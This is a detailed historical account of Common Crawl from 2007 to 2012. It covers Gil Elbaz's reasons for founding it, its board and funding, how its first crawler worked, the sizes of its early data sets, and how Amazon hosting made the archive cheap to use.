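# The founding and early years of Common Crawl, 2007 to 2012

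## Why did Gil Elbaz found Common Crawl, and who helped him run it?

Common Crawl is a California nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz, an engineer who had sold a company to Google and worked there for four years, founded it in 2007. The archive goes back to 2008. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, it holds more than 10 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), with a new crawl of about two billion pages roughly every month. Common Crawl is now best known as a source of training text for large language models, but that use came more than ten years after the founding. The early case for it was about search engines, startups and university researchers.

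### Who could copy the web in 2007

A web crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows the links in them to more pages. A "crawl" is one round of such downloading, and also the set of pages it produced. Search engines need crawls because they cannot download the web each time somebody types a query. They download pages beforehand and build an index, which, like the index of a book, lists the pages that contain each word. For the query "jaguar speed", the engine looks up the lists for both words, keeps the pages that appear on both and puts the most promising ones at the top.

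An outsider can use a search index only in the ways its owner allows, but someone who has the pages themselves can build a different index, map which sites link to which, or collect sentences that appear in two languages to train a translation program. Around 2007, a handful of companies, including Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, had large crawls of the web, but they kept the pages in-house. The nonprofit Internet Archive had been saving web pages since 1996, but mainly for people who want to look up an old version of a particular page. As MIT Technology Review's *A Free Database of the Entire Web May Spawn the Next Google* reported in January 2013, the Archive did not let anyone analyze its whole collection at once.

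The main barrier for everybody else was cost. Crawling billions of pages takes bandwidth to fetch them, disks to store them, many computers to process them and engineers to keep the system running.

The price was coming down, though. In 2004 Google engineers had published MapReduce, a way to process huge data sets by splitting the work over many machines and then combining the results. To count how many links point to each page on the web, for example, each machine goes through its own share of the pages and records the target of each link. The system then groups these records by target and other machines add them up, so no single computer has to hold the whole web. From 2006 anyone could do this with Hadoop, free software that stores data across many machines and runs MapReduce jobs on it. That year Amazon also began to rent out storage (S3) and computers by the hour (EC2), so a small group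 could use a hundred machines for an afternoon without buying any.

Common Crawl wrote in its 2011 launch post that Elbaz thought an open crawl was feasible because storage and bandwidth costs were falling and big data was becoming easier to process. He later told The Next Web (2013) that testing and training new machine-learning algorithms cost about $1,000, compared with $100,000 in the days of his first company. That comparison covers a decade or more and concerns a different kind of work, so it doesn't show what a crawl cost in 2007, but it also shows costs falling.

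### From Oingo to Google

Before founding Common Crawl, Elbaz had competed unsuccessfully in the search business. He studied engineering and economics at Caltech, graduated in 1991 and spent most of the decade as a database engineer in Silicon Valley. In 1998 he and a college friend, Adam Weissman, started Oingo in Santa Monica. Elbaz's brother Eytan was also on the founding team. They renamed the company Applied Semantics in 2001.

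The idea was to search by meaning instead of by matching words. As Elbaz explained in a 2019 interview with the podcast host Alejandro Cremades, "jaguar" can be an animal or a car, and a page about flights and hotels may be what a person searching for "travel" wants even if the word never appears on it. The founders built software that assigned meanings to text, and they were proud of the results, but they could not win searchers. Elbaz said the challenge was Google.

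So they used the same software for advertising. Their product, AdSense, worked out what a web page was about and chose ads to match. By 2003, both Google and Overture, an advertising network that Yahoo bought that year, were telling Elbaz that they planned to enter this market and that he had better sell. He sold to Google for $102 million, according to Dallas Card, a researcher who has gone through Common Crawl's finances; Business Insider says only that the price was more than $100 million. Elbaz then ran Google's engineering office in Santa Monica until he left in 2007.

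During those four years, Elbaz saw from the inside how Google, which had beaten him at search, worked. In *Factually Speaking*, an AdExchanger podcast episode from about 2019, he recalled being stunned by Google's skill at gathering consumer data and by how much it invested in talent and computing infrastructure.

### What he said then and what he said later

The best-known explanations of why Elbaz founded Common Crawl are the most recent. The surviving early record is short. The Internet Archive first captured Common Crawl's website on March 28, 2008, and Card found little on it besides a mission statement and a list of questions and answers, mostly for website owners who had noticed the crawler and wondered what it was. The mission was to "build, maintain and make widely available a comprehensive crawl of the Internet" in order to enable "a new wave of innovation, education and research".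 The mission statement does not mention Google or competition.

The foundation still used that wording in its 2015 tax filing, whose data the website Siviq has published. By 2021 it had replaced "comprehensive crawl of the Internet" with "open repository of web crawl data", a more modest and fairer description of what it had built.

In slides from 2010, Ahad Rana, the engineer who wrote the crawler, pointed out that some websites admitted only the major search engines' crawlers, an obstacle that cheaper computers could not remove. A website can set different rules for different crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages each may fetch. A new crawler that obeys the file cannot copy sites that exclude it. Common Crawl obeys it too, as Baack (2024) noted in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, so it could not copy those sites either. At most, the operator of a shared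 crawler could ask for access once, on behalf of everyone who wanted the pages.

The argument about Google's power appears plainly in 2011, when Common Crawl presented itself to the public. Nova Spivack, an entrepreneur and one of its directors, described how Elbaz had first put the idea to him. Google and Microsoft would not open their indexes, wrote Spivack, in *Announcing Common Crawl*, because they could not risk handing their "crown jewels" to possible competitors. An open nonprofit alternative would let startups innovate in search and let students and researchers study the web at scale. It would also stop any one company from "monopolizing the index of humanity's knowledge". Spivack was writing several years after the conversation, and to promote a launch. But he was there, and his post is the closest thing to a record of the original pitch. (He called the result a "5 billion page search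 index", which was generous: Common Crawl was offering pages and data about them, and anyone who wanted to search the text would have to build the index.)

Elbaz was more concrete in an interview for a January 2013 MIT Technology Review article. He recalled noticing, around five years earlier, that researchers with new ideas about web data felt they had to take jobs at Google because they could test those ideas nowhere else. He gave the example of Google's translation software, which Google could train on online text in many languages only because it had a massive crawl. His timing puts the observation in roughly 2008, so he may have made it while he was planning Common Crawl or in the months just after.

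In the Cremades interview, Elbaz used his most quoted phrase, Google's "data moat", meaning an advantage in data that rivals cannot overcome. He also said he was concerned that Google might become a "monopoly of innovation". Baack quotes the passage at length but points out that Elbaz was explaining why he started Factual, his for-profit company, and not Common Crawl. The same is true of the AdExchanger episode, in which he recalled worrying in 2007 that a "small oligopoly" of data-rich companies could stifle innovation elsewhere. By 2019 he had watched those companies grow for twelve more years, so he may have remembered the worry as sharper than it was.

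Baack thinks the reasoning also applies to Common Crawl, which is probably right. Elbaz started Common Crawl and Factual within about a year of each other, and Spivack attributed much the same fear to him in 2011, well before the podcast interviews. The worry about concentration is therefore well attested for Common Crawl, though the famous wording of it was about Factual.

### Factual, and what was free

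Factual collected data, cleaned it and sold access to it. It came to specialize in facts about places, especially local businesses, though Elbaz did not know at first that it would. Its customers included Microsoft. In 2020 it merged with Foursquare, another location-data company.

Sources disagree about whether Common Crawl began in 2007 or 2008. Fortune's *10 Questions* (2014), Lashinsky's *This Big Data Startup Offers Discounts for Customers Who Share Data* (2016) and Baack all give 2008, and Baack adds that Factual started shortly afterward. Card dates both organizations to 2007, as does the biography on Common Crawl's own *Gil Elbaz* page. None of these sources gives an incorporation date for either organization.

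The most reliable early date for either organization is December 28, 2007, when Common Crawl first received money, according to its tax filings. This fits the 2011 launch post, which placed the founding "a little under four years ago". Common Crawl came first if Factual started in 2008, perhaps by no more than weeks, but the order is unclear if Factual started in 2007. Either way, Elbaz was setting up the two at nearly the same time, so the nonprofit was not a later side project of an already successful data company.

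Elbaz had a clear idea of how Common Crawl and Factual fitted together. In a 2012 article that Baack quotes, he imagined somebody building a restaurant search app. The developer could use Common Crawl's pages for free, but would then have to find the restaurants in them, extract the addresses and remove the duplicates. Or she could pay Factual a small fee for a clean, structured list of places. Factual used Common Crawl as one of its sources. The raw material would be free to everyone, and companies would compete on what they made from it.

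This arrangement helped Elbaz's company, Factual, but it helped Factual's rivals equally, since anyone could take the same pages. If Elbaz had wanted only an input for his own company, he would not have needed to publish it. Still, the division of labor helps to explain why Common Crawl released pages in such a rough state, because it left the refining to others, including Factual.

When Elbaz and Spivack appeared on the show *This Week in Startups* in January 2012, the host asked whether Common Crawl might eventually charge for its data and tools. Spivack replied that it was better free and that he wanted it to be "like the public library system" (Domicone, 2012, *Gil Elbaz and Nova Spivack on This Week in Startups*).

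### Directors, staff and advisers

Spivack had joined the board in 2008, along with Carl Malamud, who runs Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts laws and other public records online. Elbaz already supported open-information groups, including Malamud's. The three made up a small, stable board. The filings for 2015 and 2021 both list Elbaz as president, Malamud as secretary and treasurer, and Spivack as director, each working about two hours a week without pay.

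Rana, the lead engineer, developed both the crawler and the software that processed its pages. Spivack credited Elbaz with a share in "actually building the thing", but in the launch post the credit for the system goes to Rana. By 2011 the system had produced an open collection of about five billion pages.

For its first three years or so, Common Crawl was mainly an engineering project. Once it had something to use, it needed people who could publicize it. Lisa Green joined as director in 2011 from Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the licenses that let authors share their work freely. Allison Domicone, a consultant on programs and policy, had also worked there. In the launch post, Common Crawl announced a new phase of "spreading the word" and asked for partners, shared code and invitations to meetups and hackathons.

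The advisory board dates from this second phase and had no part in the founding. Domicone (2012), in *Common Crawl's Advisory Board*, described it on February 15, 2012 as recently formed and introduced twelve members. One was Peter Norvig, director of research at Google, the company whose data advantage had worried Elbaz. Norvig was now giving unpaid advice to a project meant to reduce that advantage. His presence suggests that at least one of Google's leading researchers saw no great threat in an open crawl. It doesn't show that Google as a company supported Common Crawl, and nothing suggests that Google opened its own crawl.

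Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, also chaired Creative Commons, and another adviser, Glenn Otis Brown of Twitter, sat on its board. Green and Domicone, who were on Common Crawl's staff, also came from Creative Commons. Two more advisers, Eva Ho and Boris Shimanovsky, worked for Elbaz at Factual, where Ho ran marketing and operations and Shimanovsky was director of engineering. Bill Michels had run Yahoo's BOSS, a service that let outside developers query Yahoo's search index, so he knew the commercial version of what Common Crawl was attempting.

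Kurt Bollacker was also an adviser, and Common Crawl's *Kurt Bollacker* page describes him only in that role. He had unusually relevant experience, having been technical director of the Internet Archive and helped create CiteSeer, a search tool for scientific papers. Mat Kelcey, an engineer who specialized in machine learning and language processing, came later. Common Crawl (2012) announced his appointment on August 1 and thanked him for the help he had already given over several months.

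### The money

Elbaz paid for nearly all of Common Crawl. Card added up the tax filings and found that Elbaz gave about $4 million through his family foundation from 2007 through 2022. The only other contributions came from Microsoft, one of the two companies Spivack had named as unlikely ever to open their indexes. Microsoft gave $155,000 in two parts around the middle of the period.

An attachment to the Common Crawl Foundation's tax filing for 2021, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, lists how much the foundation received and how much it spent on charitable work each year from its first year onward.

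| Year | Received | Date of receipt | Spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | $350,000 | December 28 | $0 |
| 2008 | $400,000 | December 31 | $202,949 |
| 2009 | $0 | none | $267,109 |
| 2010 | $275,000 | January 2 | $215,960 |
| 2011 | $300,000 | December 21 | $228,326 |
| 2012 | $242,539 | various dates | $291,951 |
| Total | $1,567,539 | | $1,206,295 |

From 2008 to 2012, Common Crawl spent about $240,000 a year, roughly what one or two experienced engineers and some machines would cost in California. Elbaz's company Factual raised $25 million in a single round in December 2010, from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and Index Ventures, according to socalTECH's *Factual Pulls In $25M* (2010). Common Crawl received $275,000 that year, about a ninetieth as much.

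Common Crawl had a small budget, but Card found that it was the largest recipient of the Elbaz family foundation's giving, with the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, not far behind. The first $350,000 arrived before Common Crawl had produced a crawl or spent anything on its charitable work.

On September 23, 2009, the US tax authority ruled that Common Crawl was a private operating foundation, a charity that runs its own program rather than mainly giving grants. Such a foundation can be funded by a single donor, as Common Crawl was in these years, usually through one large payment around New Year. The 2008 gift came on December 31 and the next on January 2, 2010, so Common Crawl recorded no income in 2009 and ran its crawler all year on money it already had.

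## How did the first crawls work, and what did they collect?

Common Crawl's first crawler worked in rounds. It downloaded a long list of pages, collected the links in them, then started on a new list. Ahad Rana, who wrote the crawler, explained its design in a talk to a Hadoop user group, and Common Crawl shared his slides in an October 27 blog post, *SlideShare* (2010). The system ran on 30 machines: 24 for Hadoop, four for crawling and two database servers.

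### One round of crawling

Each round went like this:

1. Choose addresses from the database of known ones, by rank (how important a page seemed) and freshness (how recently the crawler had fetched it).
2. Fetch the pages, with several crawlers working independently of one another.
3. Store the raw pages in Hadoop.
4. Parse the pages to extract their links, remove duplicates, and pack the rest into ARC files, an archive format that holds many saved pages in one compressed file.
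5. Update the link graph (the record of which pages link to which) and recompute PageRank from it.
6. Make the next list of addresses.

Since the crawlers got their lists in advance, they could not follow a newly found link until a later round.

PageRank scores a page by how many pages link to it and how important those pages are. In the textbook version, every page starts with the same score, which it divides equally among its links. For example, a page with a score of 6 and three links contributes 2 to each page it links to. A page's new score is the sum of the contributions it receives, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. MapReduce handles this kind of weighted link counting well. Common Crawl's *Answers to Recent Community Questions* (2011) warned that the foundation's scores might not match Google's closely, because it did not use Google's algorithm.

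The crawlers also had to avoid overloading websites. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an undated page from the years of the old crawler, the system sorted each list by site before dividing it among the crawlers, and strictly limited how fast it fetched from any one site. Site owners could slow it further or block it by adding a line to robots.txt.

Rana gave a speed of about 250 addresses a second, by which he must have meant the speed of each crawler. At that rate, Common Crawl's eight crawlers could fetch 2,000 a second, or about 173 million a day, which is enough to reach the average of about 100 million a day that he reported. If 250 were the total for all eight, they could have fetched only about 22 million a day.

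Waiting between requests probably explains some of the gap between 173 million and 100 million. Sebastian Nagel, who became Common Crawl's crawl engineer in 2016, wrote in his slides *Common Crawl* (2023) that the later crawler waited at least five seconds between requests to the same site. At that rate, a crawler can fetch at most 17,280 pages a day from one site, however fast its connection, so it would have to work on almost 6,000 sites at once, all day, to reach 100 million.

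Even at 100 million pages a day, the crawlers would have needed only 50 days to fetch five billion pages, but the first two data sets took more than two years. For most of that time, the crawlers must have been idle, running far more slowly, or fetching pages that Common Crawl did not publish.

### Keeping track of 14 billion addresses

To choose what to fetch next, the system needed a record of every address it had come across, about 14 billion by 2010. It turned each address into a 128-bit fingerprint, a number that takes up 16 bytes however long the address is. The fingerprints alone took up about 224 gigabytes.

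Rana split the database into 92 pieces, called shards, of about 150 million addresses each, so that many machines could work on it at the same time. One part of the fingerprint stood for the site and another for the full address. Only the address part decided which shard an address went to, so the pages of a large site such as Wikipedia would be spread roughly evenly across the shards.

If the site part of the URL had determined the shard instead, all the pages of a huge blogging service would have landed in one shard, and every job would have had to wait for the machine processing it. But spreading the pages out meant that no shard had a complete list of any site's pages. To make a crawl list sorted by site, the system had to bring each site's pages back together, which MapReduce also does well.

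### Finding copies that are not quite identical

The same text often appears at many web addresses, with a different date or advertisement on each page. An exact comparison misses these copies, so Common Crawl used two techniques, shingling and simhash, to find them.

Shingling cuts a text into short overlapping phrases. With three words per phrase, "cheap flights to Rome today" becomes "cheap flights to", "flights to Rome" and "to Rome today". If another page has "tonight" instead of "today", only the last phrase changes. Two long pages that differ by only a few words therefore share nearly all their phrases.

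Comparing the phrases of billions of pages with one another would take far too long. Simhash condenses each page's phrases into one short fingerprint, built so that similar pages get similar fingerprints. It first turns each phrase into a string of ones and zeros, then gives each position in the fingerprint the digit that most of the strings have there. Suppose the three phrases above become 1011, 1001 and 0011. The first position has two ones and a zero, so the fingerprint starts with 1. The second has only zeros, so the next digit is 0, and the full fingerprint is 1011. Now suppose "to Rome tonight" replaces the third phrase and becomes 0111. The second position now has two zeros and a one, but the fingerprint is still 1011, so the system can identify the two texts as near-copies.

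Real fingerprints are longer. In the 2012 data, Common Crawl stored a 64-bit fingerprint for each text page, according to Common Crawl's *About the Data Set*. The system looked for copies only after downloading the pages, so duplicates still used bandwidth.

### Three data sets and their sizes

Common Crawl published three data sets from these years. Common Crawl (2025) listed them in notes on converting the old ARC files to a newer format. (A tebibyte, or TiB, is about 1.1 terabytes.)

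| Data set | Crawled | ARC files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | May 2008 to January 2009 | 12 TiB |
| Second | July 2009 to September 2010 | 29 TiB |
| Third | January to June 2012 | 89 TiB |
| Total | | 130 TiB |

The first two crawls probably did not use Apache Nutch, an open-source crawler, although it is listed in the notes as their software. Rana was describing his own crawler in 2010, Common Crawl did not crawl with Nutch according to its old question-and-answer page, and Nagel dates the in-house crawler to 2008.

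The sizes that Common Crawl and others have published over the years appear to conflict, mostly because they cover different data sets or because some are for compressed files and others for uncompressed files.

In November 2011 Common Crawl had about five billion pages in 40 TB of compressed files. These pages made up the first two data sets, which total 41 TiB (about 45 TB). An outside user's blog post, *common crawl visible text* (2011), reports 2.97 billion HTML pages, or 91% of the total. This implies about 3.3 billion items, fewer than Common Crawl's count. The most likely explanation is that the user processed only part of the archive, but this is a guess.

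Sebastian Spiegler, a data scientist at the startup SwiftKey and a Common Crawl volunteer, counted 3.83 billion documents and 210 TB of data for 2012 alone. Common Crawl presented his results in *A Look Inside Our 210TB 2012 Web Corpus* (2013). The 210 TB has to be the uncompressed size, since the compressed ARC files for that crawl take up 89 TiB, or 98 TB. Common Crawl's *Data Set Size & Statistics* lists the same crawl as "100 TB+" uncompressed. That is true as a minimum, but the figure looks like the compressed size, mislabeled.

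By October 2012 the published total was about eight billion pages and 120 TB. This must be all three data sets, compressed, although their combined 130 TiB would be 143 TB. Faulty files may account for some of the difference. Some ARC files from 2012 had header errors. After users reported them, Common Crawl fixed the problem and left the bad files off its list of valid ones, but kept them in storage, so a count of everything stored would exceed a count of the usable files.

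Nagel gives the most precise totals, 130 TiB and 8.5 billion page captures of 6.7 billion different addresses. A capture is one saved copy of a page. Nagel explained to a user in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries* (ht, 2017) that an address the crawler fetches twice counts as two pages. Subtracting Spiegler's 3.83 billion from 8.5 billion leaves about 4.7 billion for the first two data sets, close to the 2011 figure of five billion. So the older "page" figures were almost certainly counts of captures too, and they overstate how many different pages Common Crawl had.

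| Published figure | Data sets | Size refers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 billion pages, 40 TB (2011) | First two | Compressed files |
| 3.83 billion documents, 210 TB (Spiegler) | Third | Uncompressed content |
| 8 billion pages, 120 TB (October 2012) | All three | Compressed files, apparently |
| 8.5 billion captures, 6.7 billion addresses, 130 TiB (Nagel) | All three | Compressed files |

### What was in them

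The archive was mostly ordinary web pages. Spiegler found that 92% of the 2012 documents were HTML, 2.4% were PDFs, and the rest were images and code. Common Crawl separately counted 92.2 million PDFs, which is consistent with Spiegler's percentage. Spiegler counted 41.4 million domains, while Common Crawl counted 61 million, perhaps because Spiegler treated all the subdomains of a site as one domain.

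More than 55% of the documents came from .com addresses. YouTube, Amazon and the blog hosts Blogspot and WordPress supplied many pages, and Spiegler recommended them as sources of comments and reviews. According to Common Crawl's yearly statistics, the combined share of .com and .net fell from 80% in 2009 to 75% in 2010 and 61% in 2012.

The first crawls are a poor record of how web pages looked, because the crawler did not try to save the images and style sheets needed to display them. It also cut off very long files. It is unclear from the conversion notes whether the limit was 500 kilobytes or two megabytes.

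### What Common Crawl left out

By November 2011 the database had grown to 15 billion addresses, and Common Crawl had downloaded about a third of them. A commenter on its blog compared this unfavorably with the trillion that Google had supposedly downloaded by 2008. Common Crawl replied that Google knew of a trillion addresses but had not downloaded that many. It added that the ten billion addresses it had skipped were "not nearly as important" as the five billion it had downloaded.

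The first half of that reply is right, but the second depends on the ranking. Common Crawl could only count links on pages it had already fetched, so a good page with few links from those pages would score badly, and one with none would not be among the 15 billion. Sites that excluded the crawler were also missing.

Rana acknowledged in his slides that the crawl was not comprehensive, although the foundation still promised a comprehensive one in its mission statement. Nagel put it more bluntly in *Crawling the Web for* (2016): "Sample crawls, not a comprehensive crawl".

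Common Crawl kept spam in its archive, and in 2011 it gave two reasons. People building spam filters need spam to test them on, and Common Crawl didn't have the staff to check whether its own filter was removing good pages by mistake. This was a sensible choice for an archive with many kinds of users, because they could remove spam from their copies but could not restore a page that Common Crawl had deleted. However, everyone who wanted clean text had to remove the spam themselves, and downloading it used up crawling capacity. PageRank was a weak defense, because spammers can raise a page's score by setting up other pages that link to it. Since 2017, Common Crawl has guided its crawls with a different measure, which Nagel calls more robust against link spam.

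### Monthly updates, two years late

In the same 2011 post, Common Crawl said it had spent most of the year improving the freshness and quality of the crawl. It expected to crawl continuously in 2012 and add new data once a month.

That did not happen. Nagel's list of archive sizes by year has no entry for 2011. Common Crawl released the 2012 crawl, along with text and metadata files, on July 16, 2012 (*2012 Crawl Data Now Available*, 2012). The next release came in November 2013, according to Common Crawl's timeline, and monthly releases began in 2014. Nagel describes the period of Rana's crawler as one of yearly releases after months of crawling, which if anything overstates how often releases came out.

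The crawler's design probably contributed to this. The system had to remove duplicates and pack the files before publishing anything, and it had to update a database of billions of addresses and rank them again before crawling further. One or two engineers had to keep all of this running.

### blekko's data and the move to Nutch

On December 17, 2012, Common Crawl (2012) announced that the search engine blekko would help with its ranking by donating ranking data for 140 million websites and 22 billion pages. blekko was founded in 2007, had raised $55 million, and employed human editors to keep spam out of its results. Its list contained about 50% more pages than the 15 billion addresses Common Crawl had known a year earlier. blekko's Greg Lindahl said in *Huge Site Ranking Dataset Donated to the Common Crawl Foundation* that the public would eventually get direct access to the data.

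Blekko's donation was meant to help Common Crawl avoid spam, pornography and pages written mainly to rank well in search engines. Common Crawl still did not delete spam from the archive, but unlike in 2011, it chose pages with the help of another organization's judgment of what was spam. The donation also spared it the work of ranking billions of addresses, so that, as Nagel put it, Common Crawl had to care only about how to crawl and not what to crawl. But this made it dependent on blekko. The donations ended in early 2015, and Nagel warned that without new ones the crawls would become less fresh and cover less of the web.

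Common Crawl replaced Rana's crawler with Nutch in 2013, when it moved its crawling from a data center to rented cloud machines. Common Crawl (2014) explained that the old crawler suited many identical computers with plenty of memory. In the cloud, the machines varied with the price and could become unavailable in the middle of a job. Nutch could handle that, and because other people also maintained it, Common Crawl no longer had to maintain an entire crawler alone. Nutch also worked well with Hadoop, which had grown out of the Nutch project.

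Nutch still crawled in rounds, fetching from a list fixed in advance, and updating the address database was still slow. Common Crawl rated Nutch's speed as comparable to the old crawler's and reported 40,000 pages a second in spring 2013. This can't have been a typical speed for the whole crawl, because at that rate Common Crawl's first 2013 release, of about two billion pages, would have taken only 14 hours. Nagel gave an average of 7,000 pages a second in 2016.

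Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawler fetched 2.2 billion pages in two weeks that month. The compressed pages take up 88 TiB, almost exactly as much as the six-month crawl of 2012.

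## How did the archive become free for anyone to use?

Common Crawl started collecting pages in 2008 but did not offer them to the public until 2011. It was paying to keep the pages on Amazon's machines well before 2012, when Amazon stopped charging it. People often wrongly give 2012 as the year Amazon began hosting the archive, as the technology blog marksblogg does.

### From an empty website to a public launch

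In March 2008 Common Crawl's website offered no data. Card found that by April 2009 the site had a trial search for web addresses. By 2010 Common Crawl was uploading its pages to Amazon's S3 storage. By October 20, 2011, a new version of the website offered those pages to the public on terms Amazon calls "requester pays".

The owner of files on S3 normally pays for storage and for each download, which is risky for anyone giving away terabytes. Under requester pays, which Amazon introduced at the end of 2008, the owner pays only for storage. The downloader pays for the requests and the data transfer, as Jeff Barr of Amazon explained in *Bits For Sale*. The downloader also needs an Amazon account, because Amazon Web Services does not accept anonymous requests for such files.

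At Barr's price of one cent per 10,000 requests, a user could request every file in the archive for about 50 cents, but downloading the files was much more expensive. At the prices that took effect in February 2010, listed in Amazon Web Services' *AWS Outbound Data Transfer Prices Reduced By $0.02/GB*, downloading 40 TB would have cost about $4,800, though Amazon may have cut its prices again by late 2011. Users could avoid this charge by reading the files from a computer rented on EC2. On December 10, 2011, Mat Kelcey noted in *tokenising the visible english text of common crawl* that the data was still marked requester pays but that this made no difference to someone working from EC2.

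By then, Common Crawl had launched publicly. Common Crawl (2011) wrote in *Common Crawl Enters A New Phase*, posted on November 7, that all of its data was on S3 and "accessible to anyone via EC2". Anyone with an Amazon account could access the data. But the post also listed page ranks and link graphs as part of the open repository, and a week later ArnoldIT's *Common Crawl Makes Baby Steps Towards Google's Index Numbers* (2011) repeated that both were openly accessible.

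On November 16, Common Crawl said that its public files did not include the page ranks and other metadata it had computed, and that it expected to publish them separately. It published metadata in 2012, but its list of the fields does not include page rank. The fields do include each page's links, so users could compute their own ranks. They still could not check the scores Common Crawl had used to decide which pages were worth fetching.

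### Amazon takes over the storage bill

Amazon started its Public Data Sets program on December 4, 2008, with US census data, chemical structures and an annotated human genome. Amazon would host the data for free, and users would pay only for the computers and storage they rented for their own work (Amazon Web Services, 2008). Common Crawl (2012) announced on January 23 that its archive was now part of the program.

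The files moved from Common Crawl's own S3 storage to Amazon's, and the division of costs changed:

| Cost | Requester pays, October 2011 | Public Data Sets, January 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storing the archive | Common Crawl | Amazon |
| Requests and downloads | The user | Free to the user |
| Computers for analysis | The user | The user |

Most serious users were already working on EC2, so they probably noticed little difference in their bills. The move mattered more to people who wanted to take pages elsewhere. In a 2014 discussion titled *download ALL the data?*, one user still thought that taking data out of Amazon cost about ten cents a gigabyte. Nathaniel Smith replied that anybody could now download the pages from anywhere, anonymously and for free, and Stephen Merity of Common Crawl confirmed that the files were free.

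The savings for Common Crawl were large. The Verge's *Common crawl going after google on a non profit budget* reported in 2013 that Common Crawl had at one point paid more than $7,000 a month for storage. At that rate, a year of storage would cost more than $84,000, over a third of what the foundation spent on its charitable work in 2011. At the 15 cents per gigabyte that Barr quoted in 2008, $7,000 would pay for about 47 TB, which is consistent with the size of the first two data sets.

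Prices had fallen somewhat by the time of the move. At the rates listed in Barr's *Amazon S3 Price Reduction*, storing 40 TB cost about $5,000 a month in January 2012. But by October the archive had grown to 120 TB. Storing that much would have cost about $12,000 a month even after the price cut that February, or $146,000 a year, which was half of Common Crawl's charitable spending for 2012. Common Crawl could hardly have kept all three data sets online without Amazon's help or more money from Elbaz.

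Amazon said it hoped the program would encourage innovation and speed up discoveries. It also had a commercial reason to host popular data, because people who wanted to analyze it would rent Amazon's computers. Larry Dignan, in *Amazon Puts the Human Genome, Economic Stats in the Data Cloud*, expected the program to attract interest from universities and from businesses that analyze such data.

Amazon did not say what it expected to earn from Common Crawl's users, so any estimate is a guess. By Common Crawl's figures, one pass over the whole archive cost a user about $150. At that price, 33 passes a month would have brought in as much revenue as the storage fees Amazon had given up, and storage presumably cost Amazon less than its list price. Amazon could also gain customers who first used its service for the free data and later used it for other work.

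### Why users sent their programs to the data

Even a free download of 40 TB was impractical for most people in 2011. It would have taken 37 days at full speed over a connection of 100 megabits a second, and the user would then have needed enough disks and computers to store and process the files. Some readers asked Common Crawl to distribute the archive by torrent, which lets people downloading a file share pieces of it with one another. Common Crawl thought 40 TB was too big for this but said it might be wrong.

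A program that counts words or collects links is small enough to upload in seconds, so users sent their programs to Amazon, ran them on rented machines close to the files, and downloaded only the results.

Common Crawl estimated in November 2011 what this would cost for a simple Hadoop job over the whole corpus:

1. One rented machine opens ten connections to S3 and reads 1 MB a second over each, or 10 MB a second in all.
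2. A hundred such machines read 1,000 MB a second. That is 3.6 TB an hour, which Common Crawl rounded down to 3 TB.
3. At 3 TB an hour, they need about 16 hours to read 50 TB, or 1,600 machine-hours.
4. At $0.085 per machine-hour, the reading costs $136, which Common Crawl gave as about $130. Combining the results and storing them brings the total to about $150.

Amazon charged by the machine-hour, so using many machines cost no more than using one. A single machine would also have cost $136, but it would have needed 67 days to do the same work.

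Common Crawl said the corpus was 40 TB but used 50 TB in the calculation, probably because it counted between 400,000 and 500,000 files of 100 MB each. With 40 TB and the unrounded speed, reading the corpus would take 11 hours and cost about $94.

In other ways, the estimate was optimistic. It assumed that each machine could process pages as fast as it read them, which is reasonable for a simple count but less so for a program that has to parse the code of every page. It also left out failed attempts. Kelcey had to write his copying program to retry files and to continue when some could not be read at all.

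### Twenty-five cents and twenty-five dollars

Common Crawl also advertised much smaller jobs at much lower prices. Its tutorial *MapReduce for the Masses*, from December 16, 2011, promised readers that they could run their first Hadoop job with five minutes of work and 25 cents. Readers copied a ready-made word-counting program, uploaded it to S3 and started it through Elastic MapReduce, an Amazon service that sets up Hadoop on rented machines. They had their results about ten minutes later.

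The program read one file of pages that the crawler had fetched around 6 p.m. on January 7, 2010, though the tutorial described this as running a word count "against the Internet". The file was about 100 MB, or roughly 1/400,000 of the corpus. Most of the 25 cents must have gone on starting the machines, since one machine could read the file in ten seconds at the speed in Common Crawl's estimate. A reader could run the same program on everything from 2010 by changing the file name to "2010/", but that would cost much more.

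In January 2013 Common Crawl's director, Lisa Green, told MIT Technology Review that a programmer could set up an Amazon account and start working with the data for about $25. At the rates in the 2011 estimate, $25 would pay for reading roughly 10 TB of the archive, which the magazine put at 81 TB.

### Text files, metadata and a ready-made machine

For a project in 2011, Kelcey wanted the visible English text of the pages. Before he could analyze it, his programs had to pick out the HTML pages, work out each one's character encoding, remove the markup and identify the language. The encoding that websites declared was wrong about 30% of the time, so he ignored it and used software to guess the encoding from the content. Anyone else who wanted text had to do much the same work and pay for the machines to do it.

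Common Crawl released its 2012 crawl in July of that year. Besides the ARC files, it published text-only files with each page's title, description and visible text in one standard character encoding, so users didn't each have to extract the text themselves. Common Crawl reported "dramatic reductions in CPU consumption" for programs that used these files, but gave no figures.

The saving came partly from skipping the conversion and partly from having less to read, since the text files were on average a fifth of the size of the raw content. If the compressed files shrank in the same proportion, a job limited by reading speed would have cost about a fifth as much. The text files covered only HTML pages and news feeds, so anyone who wanted the text of PDFs still had to extract it. Common Crawl also did not make text files for the two older data sets.

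The metadata files recorded the result of each attempt to fetch a page, including failures, along with the page's title and links. They used JSON, a common text format that labels each piece of information. Someone counting the pages that linked to Facebook could read the links in these files without opening the pages. Each entry also gave the page's exact position in the ARC files.

The third addition was a machine image, a saved copy of a computer with its software already installed, which anyone could start on EC2. According to Common Crawl's *Quick Start*, the image came with example programs, a small Hadoop installation for testing, and scripts for sending larger jobs to Elastic MapReduce. One example counted the pages from each domain. Users could try a program on the small installation and find their mistakes before paying for a larger job.

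### Finding the pages of one site

All of this suited people who wanted to read the whole archive, but someone who wanted only the pages from Wikipedia also had to read nearly all of it. Those pages were scattered among more than 200,000 files, and searching them all cost a few hundred dollars, according to Common Crawl's early 2013 post announcing its first URL index. Users of the 2012 crawl could have searched its smaller metadata files for less money, but they would still have had to go through the records for every site to find those for one site.

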